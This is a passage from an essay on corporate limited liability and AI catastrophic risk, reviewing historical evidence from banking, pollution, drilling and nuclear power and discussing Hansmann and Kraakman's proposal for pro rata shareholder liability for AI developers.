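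Limited liability may be part of the reason investors have not considered catastrophic risk. Studying a remote danger takes time and money, and an investor who would bear only a small part of the harm has less reason to do it. Insurers, who can gain only a premium but might have to pay a very large claim, have started to exclude AI from their policies. This suggests that people take a risk more seriously when they have more to lose. The comparison is imperfect, because insurers also avoid risks that are merely hard to price, and their exclusions cover everyday problems as well as disasters.

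Bond prices could help separate these explanations. Lenders get no share of an AI company's success, so they should charge about one extra percentage point of interest for each 1 percent yearly chance of a collapse that leaves nothing to repay the loan. The extra interest on a developer's long-term bonds would also cover the risk of ordinary business failure, so it would give a rough upper limit on the chance of ruin that lenders expect. If it were close to zero, investors would probably be financing the company because they saw little danger of ruin, rather than because limited liability protected them from a danger they took seriously.

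A more direct test would be to change how much owners could lose without changing the business. No frontier AI company has been through such a change, but banks and industrial companies have.

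## Did owners in other industries take fewer risks when they were exposed to liability?

In most of the studies, owners took fewer risks when they were exposed to liability. Bankers took fewer chances when they had more to lose, and factories polluted more after courts gave their parent companies better protection from liability. But some studies found no effect, and nobody has studied owners whose company could do trillions of dollars of harm.

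Evidence is scarce because a country usually applies one liability rule to everyone, as Carney points out. Researchers have had to look for places where similar companies faced different rules, or where the rule changed on a known date. Both occurred in American banking before the Second World War.

### Banks with double liability

Shareholders in most American banks once had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned shares with a face value of $100 lost them and could owe up to another $100 towards the bank's debts. John Sherman, a senator who helped design the national banking system in the 1860s, said the rule would "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations." Courts enforced the rule. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) cites an estimate that shareholders of failed national banks paid $68.4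 million between 1865 and 1934, about 28 percent of what creditors had lost.

National banks had double liability everywhere, but each state chose the rule for the banks it chartered. *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) uses this variation to compare 84 banks in California, Illinois and Missouri between 1900 and 1915. Banks under stricter liability rules had steadier share prices and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets after losing money, when limited liability makes gambling most tempting. Esty separately found that fewer new banks opened where liability was stricter, which is consistent with Hansmann and Kraakman's argument about entry. This evidence is limited because the main comparison covers only three states, and California differed from Missouri in many ways besides its banking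 law.

*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) used state totals from 1892 to 1930 and found that states with double liability had fewer bank failures in normal times but more during crises, particularly in 1930. If that is right, the rule was least effective in crises, when it was especially important. But state totals combine big city banks with the small rural banks that failed most often, so Grossman may have been comparing different kinds of bank.

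### Neighbouring states in the Depression

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tried to remove such differences. They paired six states that had ordinary limited liability with neighbours that had double liability, such as Alabama with Georgia and Connecticut with Massachusetts. The states in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, and their national banks failed at similar rates, which suggests the Depression hit both about equally hard. They then kept only banks of similar size, about 4,200 in all, and recorded what had happened to each by February 1933.

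| What happened to the bank | Double liability | Ordinary limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Another bank took it over | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Closed, then reopened | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Raised new capital after losses | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Any of these | 29% | 37% |

In all eight comparisons, banks with ordinary limited liability got into trouble more often than banks whose owners faced more liability. Some states appear twice because they lay in two Federal Reserve districts. Takeovers account for most of the gap. In the Depression, takeovers were usually rescues, because a bank that had lost much of its capital needed a stronger bank to take on its debts.

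The two groups had looked equally safe in 1928, with similar borrowing and cash. Aldunate and colleagues conclude that the owners with less to lose had made worse loans, or had gambled more once the losses began. Reports on the closed banks support this, since unpaid loans caused most of the extra closures, and depositors rushing to withdraw their money caused far fewer.

Double liability gave a bank no extra money to absorb losses until after it had failed, so the rule must have worked by changing how people behaved. Making shareholders pay for an AI disaster would also have to work that way, since the payments would come too late to prevent it.

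Double liability raised bank owners' maximum loss by about 50 percent rather than doubling it, because the face value of the shares made up only about half of an average bank's equity. Most of the rest was retained profit. Distress was a little over a fifth less common under double liability. In the earlier model, owners with 50 percent more to lose would accept a third less risk, or 18 percent less if risk falls in inverse proportion to spending. The observed reduction falls between these two predictions, though the match may be luck, because many banks failed for reasons their owners could not control.

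The main weakness is that the 4,200 banks were in only 12 states, so there were just 12 sets of state laws to compare. When Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to adjust for local conditions, the gap grew to 10 percentage points but became less certain, with about a one-in-ten probability of a gap that large arising by chance. Controlling for all the other differences in state regulation at once reduced the gap to 6.3 points. The gap probably wasn't caused by cautious bankers choosing national charters and leaving the reckless ones under state law, because it was at least as large among banks too small to qualify for a national charter.

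### Bankers who married at the right time

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares individual bankers rather than states. Traditionally, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, and his creditors could take it. New England's states changed this in the nineteenth century, but generally only for new marriages. Two managers of similar banks could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

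Between 1867 and 1880, banks run by men who had married after the change borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. Bankers who married after the change were often younger, and young men may take more risks whatever the law. However, the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which age alone would not explain.

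This is the most direct evidence that personal exposure to liability changes how people run a company, but we can infer much less from it about shareholders who have no part in running one.

### The end of double liability

Congress and the states dismantled double liability in the 1930s. Mitchener and Richardson followed state-chartered banks from 1910 to 1955, using national banks in the same states to adjust for local conditions. In the 1920s, the average bank had about $7 of assets for each dollar of its owners' equity. Under double liability the figure was $0.50 to $0.72 lower, so a bank with $50,000 of capital would have had up to $36,000 less in loans and other investments. An average bank that could have lost 19.2 percent of the value of its loans before becoming insolvent without double liability could have lost 20.8 percent with it.

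Those estimates come from state totals, and lawmakers rarely changed the liability rule alone. At least 15 states removed double liability only for banks that joined the new federal deposit insurance scheme, and at least 12 required banks to retain more of their profits. Deposit insurance can encourage risk, because insured depositors have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Retaining profits has the opposite effect. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later change came from the liability rule.

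The rule was repealed partly because it angered shareholders who could hardly have stopped a bank from making a bad loan. Many had bought their shares during the stock-market boom of the 1920s or inherited them from relatives who had known the bank's managers. They received demands for money in the middle of the Depression, when many were already in financial trouble. Lawmakers also worried that the rule discouraged people from investing in banks that badly needed capital.

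### Results that point the other way

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, found no sign that double liability made banks safer before the Depression. They compared state banks in New York, which had double liability, with state banks in New Jersey, which did not. All the banks were members of the Federal Reserve, so they followed the same capital and reserve rules. The study used national banks in each state to control for local conditions. From 1925 to 1929, state banks with double liability held no more cash or equity than those without it.

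Their explanation is that double liability also protected depositors, who then had less reason to watch the bank. Double liability makes owners more careful, but it also makes depositors less likely to withdraw money from a careless bank, and the two effects can cancel out. Depositors did behave as if they felt safer with double liability. During the Depression, banks without it lost an extra 2.75 percent of their deposits every six months, even though they paid higher interest.

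Aldunate and colleagues suggest instead that depositors may have been leaving weaker banks, since banks without double liability failed more often in their study. They also point out that cash and equity are poor measures of hidden risk. A banker can keep plenty of cash and still lend the rest to people who are unlikely to repay it. The comparison between New York and New Jersey is therefore stronger evidence about how depositors behaved than about how much risk owners took.

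Other studies differ on when liability helps. Aldunate and colleagues cite work by Tyler Goodspeed showing that, before 1863, banks with ordinary limited liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but no more likely to fail in normal years. This is almost the reverse of what Grossman found. They also mention a study of around 40 New York City banks, in which those with limited liability had less volatile assets between 1929 and 1933, and a county-level study of the same years that found no clear relationship. But evidence from Britain supports the theory. Between 1878 and 1912, banks whose shareholders could owe more appear to have taken less risk, according to *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I*.

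The Depression study deserves the most weight, because it tracked the failure of individual banks and compared each group with similar neighbours. Together with the findings on bankers' marriages, it provides fairly strong evidence that bank owners took less risk when they were exposed to liability. The evidence that they also borrowed less is weaker, and theory doesn't clearly predict that they would, because lenders may be willing to lend more to a bank they trust to be careful.

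### Dangerous trades and small companies

Banks mostly harm people who chose to lend to them, whereas industrial companies, like AI developers, can injure strangers.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins studied what happened as American companies became more exposed to lawsuits over diseases that take years to appear. They compared industries by how much contact workers had with cancer-causing substances, and found that the number of small companies grew faster where workers had more contact. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

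If the estimate is right, greater liability moved some dangerous work to companies that could close before anyone fell ill, but this did not in itself make the work safer. The number of small companies can also grow for other reasons, such as new technology or outsourcing by large companies. The study counted companies but did not observe why their owners had set them up or whether more workers became ill.

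Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how pollution changed after the Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling, which made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Courts in some parts of the country already protected parents in this way, so the ruling changed little there. Toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants rose by 5 to 9 percent in places where courts had been readier to hold parents liable, compared with plants where the law had changed little.

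The subsidiaries had invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and had not increased production. The effect was stronger at subsidiaries closer to insolvency, whose parents gained most from the ruling. The plants reported their own emissions, so some changes in pollution may be missing from the data. The larger limitation is that this pollution is routine, and a company can see what it saves by allowing more of it. Managers may respond differently to the risk of an accident that none of them has experienced.

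### Making drillers find a guarantor

Oil and gas wells can leak into groundwater if their owners abandon them unsealed. A small driller can take the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to seal the well. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require all drillers to provide financial security, usually a bond. A bond is a promise by another company, often an insurer, to pay if the driller doesn't. The issuer charges for the bond and can demand collateral, so a driller with little money and a bad record may not be able to get one.

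In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that about 6 percent of producers left the industry when the requirement began to apply to them. Those that left were mostly small, and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80 percent of the remaining producers cut oil production by about 4 percent on average. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems also fell sharply.

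The Texas rule seems to have reduced both problems in the earlier theory, because it drove out companies that were worth running only while someone else paid for their damage, and it made the others more careful. But the state knew roughly what sealing a well would cost, insurers could afford to guarantee it, and the harm was small enough for a bond to cover much of it, none of which is true of the largest AI disasters.

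### When polluting pays

A company that can pay for all the harm it causes may still choose to cause it. Shapira and Zingales (2017) studied such a case in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* For decades, the chemical company DuPont released C8, a toxic substance used to make Teflon, from a plant in West Virginia. In 1984, managers discussed reducing the pollution but decided to continue it. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion.

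Shapira and Zingales used DuPont's internal documents, which lawsuits had made public, to work out what its managers had known. They ruled out ignorance, bad luck and poor corporate governance as explanations for the pollution. They found that, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, continuing to pollute was the profitable choice for shareholders at the time, though it was very harmful to society.

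Delay helps explain why. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $1 billion bill due in 30 years is worth only about $57 million today. If the chance that anyone will discover the pollution and prove it did harm is also only one in five, the expected cost falls to about $11 million. DuPont could pay far more than that, so limited liability was not the reason its shareholders gained. Exposing them to more liability would have made little difference unless it also made detection more likely.

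DuPont's managers knew enough to discuss the problem in detail. The case therefore doesn't fit an argument Carney describes, that the threat of mass lawsuits cannot make companies more careful because the harms are often ones nobody could have foreseen. Frontier AI developers have published long warnings about their products, so they would also find it hard to argue that a catastrophe had been completely unforeseeable, although the particular way it happened might still surprise them.

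One company's history cannot show how common such decisions are, and lawsuits tend to reveal the worst cases. DuPont's later conduct illustrates another way to limit exposure. In 2015 it turned the business that included the plant into a separate company, Chemours, which took on much of the liability. Chemours sued in 2019, arguing that DuPont had greatly understated the costs, and the companies later agreed to share them.

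### Why nuclear companies wanted a cap

In the 1950s, the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Large manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, told Congress that they could not continue without protection from liability. A Westinghouse vice-president said the company could not risk its financial stability for a project that was fairly small by its standards.

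Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant operators had to buy the available private insurance, the government promised to pay up to another $500 million, and nobody would owe victims anything beyond the combined $560 million. The protection covered suppliers of reactors and parts as well as plant operators.

Limited liability already protected the personal assets of these companies' shareholders, but it did not protect the companies' own assets. General Electric could still have lost its turbine factories in a lawsuit over a faulty reactor.

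Suppose two suppliers, one with $50 million of assets and the other with $2 billion, could each earn $10 million by building a reactor that has a 1 percent chance of doing $7 billion of damage. Neither can lose more than its assets, so the expected loss is $0.5 million for the small supplier and $20 million for the large one, and only the small supplier takes the job. If insurers and the government would pay all the damages up to a legal cap, and nobody would owe anything above it, both suppliers would accept. This protection is worth 40 times as much to the large supplier because it has 40 times the assets.

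A large manufacturer could have tried to put its nuclear work into a small subsidiary. This was probably less attractive in practice, because electricity companies wanted a supplier with enough money to honor its guarantees, and the parent might still have been sued over its own engineers' work. Some electricity companies did share the risk through a separate business. For example, a group of New England utilities jointly owned Yankee Atomic, which built one of the first American nuclear plants.

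The companies may also have exaggerated. The law gave them up to $500 million of government protection per accident for a small fee, which any business would have wanted, so their testimony alone doesn't prove that they would have left. But a supplier with very little to lose would have had less reason to ask for protection, so the companies most likely asked because their other assets were exposed.

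Hyperscalers that develop AI themselves are in a similar position, since their other businesses are also exposed to liability. The nuclear case suggests they would be more cautious than a developer with no other business, or would press for a legal cap. They could also buy a minority stake in another developer, which puts much less at risk than developing AI themselves. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are consistent with this, but both companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest.

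But Google and Meta have developed their own models without a cap on their liability, perhaps because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely or expect courts to be lenient. The nuclear companies had less reason to believe either, because a government study had estimated the cost of the worst accident and insurers had refused to cover most of it.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a version of the nuclear rules for AI, with compulsory insurance and a liability cap well above what developers could pay. Trout argues that such a cap need not make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would lead to more care. The first argument works for a developer with few assets. But Google and Microsoft are each worth far more than $200 billion, so a cap at that level would remove much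 of the exposure that gives them more reason than a start-up to be careful.

The nuclear industry also shows that companies may monitor one another's safety when they share the cost of accidents. Changes to the law in 1975 required reactor operators to contribute if the damages from an accident at any operator's plant exceeded the plant's insurance. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout recounts that when a utility's two top executives ignored warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal. Operators also feared tighter regulation and a public backlash, so it is unclear how much of this vigilance came from shared liability.

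### Risk-taking in the laboratory

Experimenters can change liability while keeping everything else the same. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, asked participants to make risky investments. Participants took more risk when other people in the experiment bore part of the losses, even though they knew the losses would fall on others.

Holmén, Kirchler and Kleinlercher ran an experiment that was closer to a stock market in *Do option-like incentives induce overvaluation?* (2014). Some traders shared in gains but were protected against losses, much like the owner of a call option, while others shared in both. The protected traders took more risk, and prices rose higher in markets where traders were paid this way. It made sense for them to buy at inflated prices because someone else would cover much of the loss if prices fell. This suggests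 that limited liability could affect how much money goes into an industry, as well as how carefully its companies behave.

The results are less clear when people have to pay for safety. In *Relative performance of liability rules* (2014), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues had participants play companies that could spend money to make an accident less likely. Participants did more to prevent accidents when they were liable, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicted, mainly because many paid for safety even when they weren't liable. Prevention didn't differ noticeably between companies that could afford to compensate their victims in full and those that couldn't, as the model had predicted for the amounts involved.

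These experiments show that people respond to protection from losses, but that some also care about the people they might hurt. The sums were small, and participants could lose only what the experimenters had given them. They also did not have to answer to investors or worry that a competitor would get ahead, and those pressures could weaken the concern they showed for strangers.

### What carries over to AI

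The banking evidence applies best to owners who also run the company. Federal law required each director of a national bank to own shares, usually with a face value of at least $1,000, and the bank's top officers sat on its board. Founders and senior staff at AI companies are in a similar position, because they have influence over the company and a large part of their wealth at stake in it. Anthropic's public shareholders are more like the people who inherited bank shares in the 1920s. They could lose more under a stricter liability rule, but they have almost no votes they could use to respond to it.

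Akey and Appel's results extend the evidence to large companies that control a subsidiary. A hyperscaler with an AI subsidiary might therefore become more careful if courts could hold it liable for the subsidiary's accidents. The results don't show that a hyperscaler would also become more careful if it owned 14 percent of a developer and had no say in its safety testing.

One objection to double liability matters less for AI. In Anderson and colleagues' theory, depositors who felt protected by double liability stopped watching their bank. The potential victims of an AI disaster are mostly strangers who cannot monitor the developer or withdraw anything from it, so promising to compensate them would do little to weaken market discipline. Lenders and business customers, however, would have less reason to monitor the developer if the same promise covered their losses.

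Bank owners could also learn from other people's mistakes. Around a third of the banks in the Depression study got into trouble within about four years, and earlier crises had already shown owners what a bad loan could cost. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. If a new rule lowered each company's yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, researchers would need about 23,500 company-years of data under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five developers under each rule, that would take 4,700 years. Owners would find it just as hard to learn from experience whether their precautions were working.

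The harms also differ in size. A failed bank's depositors could lose no more than they had deposited, so extra payments from shareholders could cover a useful part of the shortfall. Raising the maximum loss of Anthropic's shareholders by 50 percent, as double liability did for bank owners, would take it from $1.75 trillion to about $2.6 trillion, only about half the harm from a $5 trillion disaster.

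Finally, bankers already knew they could reduce risk by refusing doubtful loans, and drillers by sealing wells. AI developers know how to reduce some risks, for example by protecting a model from theft, but they have no proven method for making a much more capable model reliably follow people's intentions. Without one, owners who fear liability can reduce the danger only by paying for research that may fail, or by building and releasing powerful models more slowly.

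## How would pro rata shareholder liability work?

Even if owners take fewer risks when they have more to lose, making them liable could do more harm than good. Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Fischel, a law professor, made the classic case for protecting owners in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). They argue that large companies work because people can invest in them without knowing how to run them, and that limited liability makes this easy.

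Shareholders who can lose only a small investment have less need to watch the managers closely or find out how rich the other shareholders are. Each share is worth the same to everyone, so it can trade at a single price that reflects what investors know about the company. Someone who thinks the managers are doing badly can buy control without becoming liable for the company's debts, and the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to do better. Investors can also safely own shares in many companies, which leaves managers free to back risky projects that are worthwhile on average.

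Easterbrook and Fischel accept that limited liability leaves some accident victims uncompensated, but think insurance reduces the problem, because managers whose careers depend on one company want it to have enough insurance to survive. This helps little with catastrophes, since insurers exclude very large losses. Easterbrook and Fischel add that a company facing such losses may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk and keep little capital.

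They also treat the survival of limited liability as evidence that it works. Lenders to small companies often demand personal guarantees from the owners, which shows that it is easy to contract around the rule, yet lenders to large companies rarely do. This is good evidence about what suits lenders, but it has almost no bearing on accident victims, who never had a chance to ask for a guarantee. In a related objection, LoPucki argues that limited liability attracts capital only to the extent that companies avoid paying for the harm they do.

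### A hotel fire with three owners

Under pro rata shareholder liability, each shareholder owes a share of the unpaid damages equal to the fraction of the company they own. Several of the arguments above instead assume joint and several liability, under which victims can make any one owner pay the whole unpaid debt. That owner must then try to collect the other owners' shares from them.

Hansmann and Kraakman compare the two rules using a hotel company with three owners. A wealthy investor holds 5 percent, and two hoteliers with little money hold the rest. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose the investor has $500 million of other wealth and each hotelier has $1 million.

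| Owner | Stake | Other wealth | Pays under joint and several liability | Pays under pro rata liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy investor | 5% | $500 million | $198 million | $10 million |
| First hotelier | 47.5% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second hotelier | 47.5% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total for victims | | | $200 million | $12 million |

If each hotelier had $100 million instead, they could pay their own $95 million portions, and the investor would pay $10 million under either rule. Under joint and several liability, her bill therefore depends on how rich the hoteliers are. She would want to inspect their finances before investing, and to stop them from selling to someone poorer. Under pro rata liability she owes $10 million whatever they own, so she has no reason to check.

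Three people could perhaps agree to show one another their finances, but this would be harder for the shareholders of a listed company, who change every day. Under joint and several liability, a share would also be worth less to a billionaire than to a student, because victims would pursue the billionaire first. Under pro rata liability, both would expect to owe the same amount per share, so the share could still trade at one price.

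The choice of rule matters even more for diversification, because under joint and several liability, spreading money across more companies makes an investor less safe. Suppose each of 100 companies has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident so costly that victims would take everything a wealthy shareholder owned. An investor with shares in one of these companies would face a 0.1 percent yearly risk of ruin, while an investor with shares in all of them would face a risk of about 9.5 percent.

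Under pro rata liability, an investor with a small stake would owe only a small amount. Hansmann and Kraakman think that even a catastrophe would rarely cost more than about five times what a public company is worth. At that level, an investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, including the value of her shares. In the earlier example, where the harm was ten times the company's value, she would lose $50,000. That would be painful, but she could limit the loss to $10,000 by putting only 1 percent of her portfolio in the company.

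A follow-up article, *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992), describes a hypothetical gas leak from a chemical plant in Illinois that kills 2,000 people and maims 8,000. The damages come to $10 billion, but the subsidiary that runs the plant has $20 million and its parent has $5 billion. A woman with a $100 million portfolio owns $50,000 of the parent's shares. Under a pro rata rule, she would lose those shares and pay nearly $50,000 more, for a total loss of about 0.1 percent of her portfolio. The article also describes a widower who has put all his savings into an oil company that a spill then bankrupts. He ends up poor even with limited liability, because he didn't diversify.

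Some of Easterbrook and Fischel's concerns would remain under pro rata liability. Shareholders would spend somewhat more on monitoring managers, though Hansmann and Kraakman count this as a benefit if it makes companies safer. They concede that investors would find it riskier to build up a controlling stake in a hazardous company, so there might be fewer takeovers and fewer large shareholders monitoring managers, but they expect this effect to be small.

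The hotel victims, however, get $12 million under the pro rata rule instead of $200 million. Joint and several liability gives a rich owner a reason to make sure the company is insured or the other owners can pay, and the pro rata rule removes that reason. Carney notes that the pro rata rule also makes the victims, rather than the richest shareholder, bear the cost of collecting from each owner. For small companies, Hansmann and Kraakman would find it hard to choose between the two rules. They prefer pro rata liability for all companies because they consider it clearly better for listed ones and a single rule is simpler.

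### Which debts shareholders would owe

The proposal covers only torts. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contractual debts, because lenders and suppliers can charge for the risk of not being paid. Customers and employees are harder to classify. The test is whether someone in the victim's position could have understood the danger beforehand and refused to deal with the company. A worker who knowingly accepted a dangerous job at higher pay might be able to collect only from the company, whereas one whose employer hid the danger could also collect from the shareholders. Courts already draw a similar line when they decide whether a customer has validly given up a warranty.

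Shareholders would pay only the damages that the company could not. Hansmann and Kraakman would also change how the company's own assets are divided. Suppose it has $100 million and owes $50 million to lenders without collateral and $250 million to accident victims. Under present law, the lenders and victims share the assets in proportion to their claims, so the victims get about $83 million. Under the proposal, the lenders would first get their full $50 million. The victims would get the other $50 million and could claim the remaining $200 million from the shareholders.

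Victims would recover more than they do now if shareholders paid over a sixth of what they were billed, and less if shareholders paid under a sixth. Hansmann and Kraakman would have lenders paid before victims because they expect shareholders to be better at judging accident risks than a company's many small creditors. A lender that was good at judging those risks could still agree to be paid after the victims in exchange for more interest.

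If a mutual fund or holding company owned the shares, it would pay first, and its own investors would be liable only if it ran out of money. Hansmann and Kraakman would treat limited partners the same way, including most of the pension schemes and endowments that invest through venture funds. The rule would apply only to claims filed at least two years after its adoption, to give people with too much money in one company time to sell.

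Courts could also award less when individual shareholders with much of their wealth in a small company would have to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman see shareholder liability as a question for accident law, in which judges decide how much of a loss the owners should bear. Limited liability caps the owners' share in advance at the amount they invested.

### Which shareholders would owe them

Years can pass between a careless decision and a court's judgment, and the shares may change hands many times. The law therefore has to set a date and hold liable whoever owned shares on that date. The choice of date matters a great deal for AI companies, because their early backers may sell long before anyone knows what a model can do.

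Suppose an AI company releases a model in 2027 with a hidden flaw that slowly corrupts hospital records. A venture fund that has owned 1 percent of the company since its early days sells that stake to a pension fund in 2028. In January 2029 the company's managers discover the damage and realise that lawsuits are almost certain. The pension fund sells the stake to a hedge fund in February, victims sue in March, and in April the hedge fund transfers the shares to a shell company with no other assets. In 2032 a court awards the victims far more than the AI company can pay.

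| The law charges whoever held shares when | Who owes the money | What happens to the venture fund |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was caused | The venture fund and the pension fund, in proportions a court must work out | It owes part of the bill |
| The managers learned that claims were very likely | The pension fund | It owes nothing |
| The victims sued | The hedge fund | It owes nothing |
| The court gave judgment | The shell company, which can't pay | It owes nothing |

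Charging whoever held shares when the harm was caused is the hardest rule for shareholders to evade, but it may be impossible to say when that was. Asbestos injured people gradually over ten or twenty years, and a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who had owned shares in that time. Someone who had held a share for a week could never be sure they weren't liable. Waiting until judgment makes the owners easy to identify but gives them years to sell. Even the date of the first lawsuit may be too late, because after a sudden disaster like Bhopal, shareholders could sell in the days before anyone sued.

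Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable those who own shares on the earliest of three dates: when victims file their claims, when managers first become aware that claims are highly likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its debts. Managers could fix the date by announcing that a particular event might lead to claims larger than the company's value. They would have reason to act promptly, because trading in the shares might collapse until buyers knew that they would not be liable. If the managers delayed, victims could ask a court to set the date, and the court would choose the earliest plausible one.

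After that date, people could buy the shares without taking on the old claims. The former shareholders might buy insurance against the eventual judgment, as the MGM hotel company did after a fire. But the new shareholders could lose no more than their shares, so they might refuse a settlement that would spare the former shareholders a much larger bill. Hansmann and Kraakman would require managers to protect the former shareholders, if necessary by letting a separate committee negotiate on those shareholders' behalf.

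The venture fund in the example owes nothing under this rule, even though it helped to finance the flawed model. But the risk of liability may have lowered the price it got for its shares. If buyers in 2028 thought there was a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in unpaid damages, they would have expected a 1 percent stake to cost them $100 million on average, and offered that much less for it. If nobody suspected the flaw, the fund would have received the full price.

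The rule therefore gives early investors a reason to avoid dangers that later buyers will notice, but not dangers that will stay hidden until the early investors have sold. A developer's general warning that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably not set the date, because it doesn't make any particular claim highly likely. Holding shareholders liable if they own shares when the harm occurs would reach more of these investors, but it would still miss a fund that sold after the careless release and before anyone was hurt.

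### From the share price to the managers

Most shareholders have no say in how a company manages its risks, so the rule has to work mainly through the share price. In the earlier example, shareholders of a $1 trillion company chose to spend $4.6 billion on safety and bore only $2 billion of the $20 billion in expected harm. If they were liable for the rest too, and could all pay, the shares would be worth $18 billion less. Spending another $4.6 billion on safety would then cut the expected harm to $2 billion and raise the value of the shares by $13.4 billion.

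Managers would care about a lower share price because it reduces the value of their own shares and makes a takeover more likely. Investors and analysts would also ask for more information about possible accidents, because the risk of one would affect what the shares were worth. Insurers already assess such risks and could sell their assessments to investors.

All this depends on investors estimating the risk reasonably well. Suppose they thought the chance of disaster was a tenth of the true chance at every level of spending. They would expect the extra $4.6 billion to prevent only $1.8 billion of harm, and the share price would fall if the company spent it. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote mostly about chemicals, oil and drugs, where insurers had past claims to go by. Carney doubts that the rule would make companies safer if scattered shareholders are poor at monitoring managers and the likelihood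 and size of the claims are uncertain.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the same argument would excuse companies from paying for accidents at all. Suppose a company with $2 billion does $3 billion of harm. If its shareholders shouldn't owe the last $1 billion because they have too little control over the managers, they shouldn't have to lose the first $2 billion either. Even if managers ignored the share price, investors would put less money into dangerous industries once they had to pay for accidents, so fewer dangerous companies would exist.

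A defender of limited liability could answer that the first $2 billion is different because losing it bankrupts the company, and managers fear bankruptcy even if they don't care about shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman recognise this possibility but think most evidence is against it, because it would mean that businesses behave much like nonprofits. This possibility is more plausible for a company whose shareholders elect few of its directors.

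The rule would also raise some settlements. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company that does $150 million of damage and has $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance. The victim has a two-thirds chance of winning in court but could collect at most $60 million, so a trial is worth $40 million on average and an offer of $45 million looks attractive. If the shareholders had to cover the rest of the damage, a trial would be worth $100 million on average and the victim would refuse to settle for less. Owners would therefore pay more for some accidents that do not lead to bankruptcy.

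### Directors, insurance and veil piercing

Hansmann and Kraakman considered milder reforms and rejected them as general solutions. One would make directors or senior officers pay any damages the company could not. This might work for a small company that could insure itself fully. But if the possible harm was far greater than the directors' wealth, careful people would resign or spend too much on safety, and others might accept a high salary to run a reckless company, knowing they could never pay the damages. Easterbrook and Fischel also point out that directors can't diversify this risk, so placing it on them makes little sense when shareholders could bear it more cheaply.

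Compulsory insurance requires a regulator to decide how much cover each company needs and to update the amount as technology changes. New York's taxi companies carried the legal minimum, typically a small fraction of the cost of a serious accident. The largest companies could not buy enough cover. In 1990 an underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that a company could usually buy no more than $400 million to $500 million of liability insurance. The stock market can absorb much larger losses, so Hansmann and Kraakman would rather let each company and its shareholders decide how much risk to insure and how much to bear themselves. They would still require insurance in a few industries, such as oil shipping, where owners could easily transfer the dangerous assets to people with little money.

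Courts could instead pierce the corporate veil more often, for example by making parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' accidents. But a parent could escape a rule that covered only wholly owned subsidiaries by selling 5 percent of the shares to the public. If the rule covered any stake above half, the parent could reduce its stake to 49 percent and still have control. Hansmann and Kraakman predict that an earlier proposal to remove limited liability from companies with 25 or fewer shareholders would have led to many companies with 26 shareholders.

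Easterbrook and Fischel worry that making parent companies liable would favour the wrong firms. If a firm with a hundred taxis had to pay in full for every accident while the owner of a single taxi did not, single-taxi firms would have lower costs, even though larger firms tend to carry more insurance. This is a good objection to a rule that covers only some owners, but it has much less force against Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, which would also make the owner of the single taxi liable.

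In practice, they expect liability to fall mostly on parent companies and the owners of small businesses, and only rarely on public shareholders. They include public shareholders mainly because companies would otherwise sell shares to the public to avoid liability.

### Leebron's objection

According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the law professor David Leebron gave the most systematic account of why pro rata liability is better than joint and several liability. But unlike them, he wanted to keep limited liability for nearly all shareholders except parent companies. He thought the owners of small companies were badly placed to bear the risk. For listed companies, he expected the cost of collecting from each shareholder to be "so high that it would not be worth it" in almost every case.

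If Leebron is right about collection, investors won't expect to pay damages, so the share price would hardly change and managers would have no new reason to be careful. Hansmann and Kraakman are more optimistic because institutions and wealthy people own most shares and because a court needs to establish little more than who held them on the chosen date.

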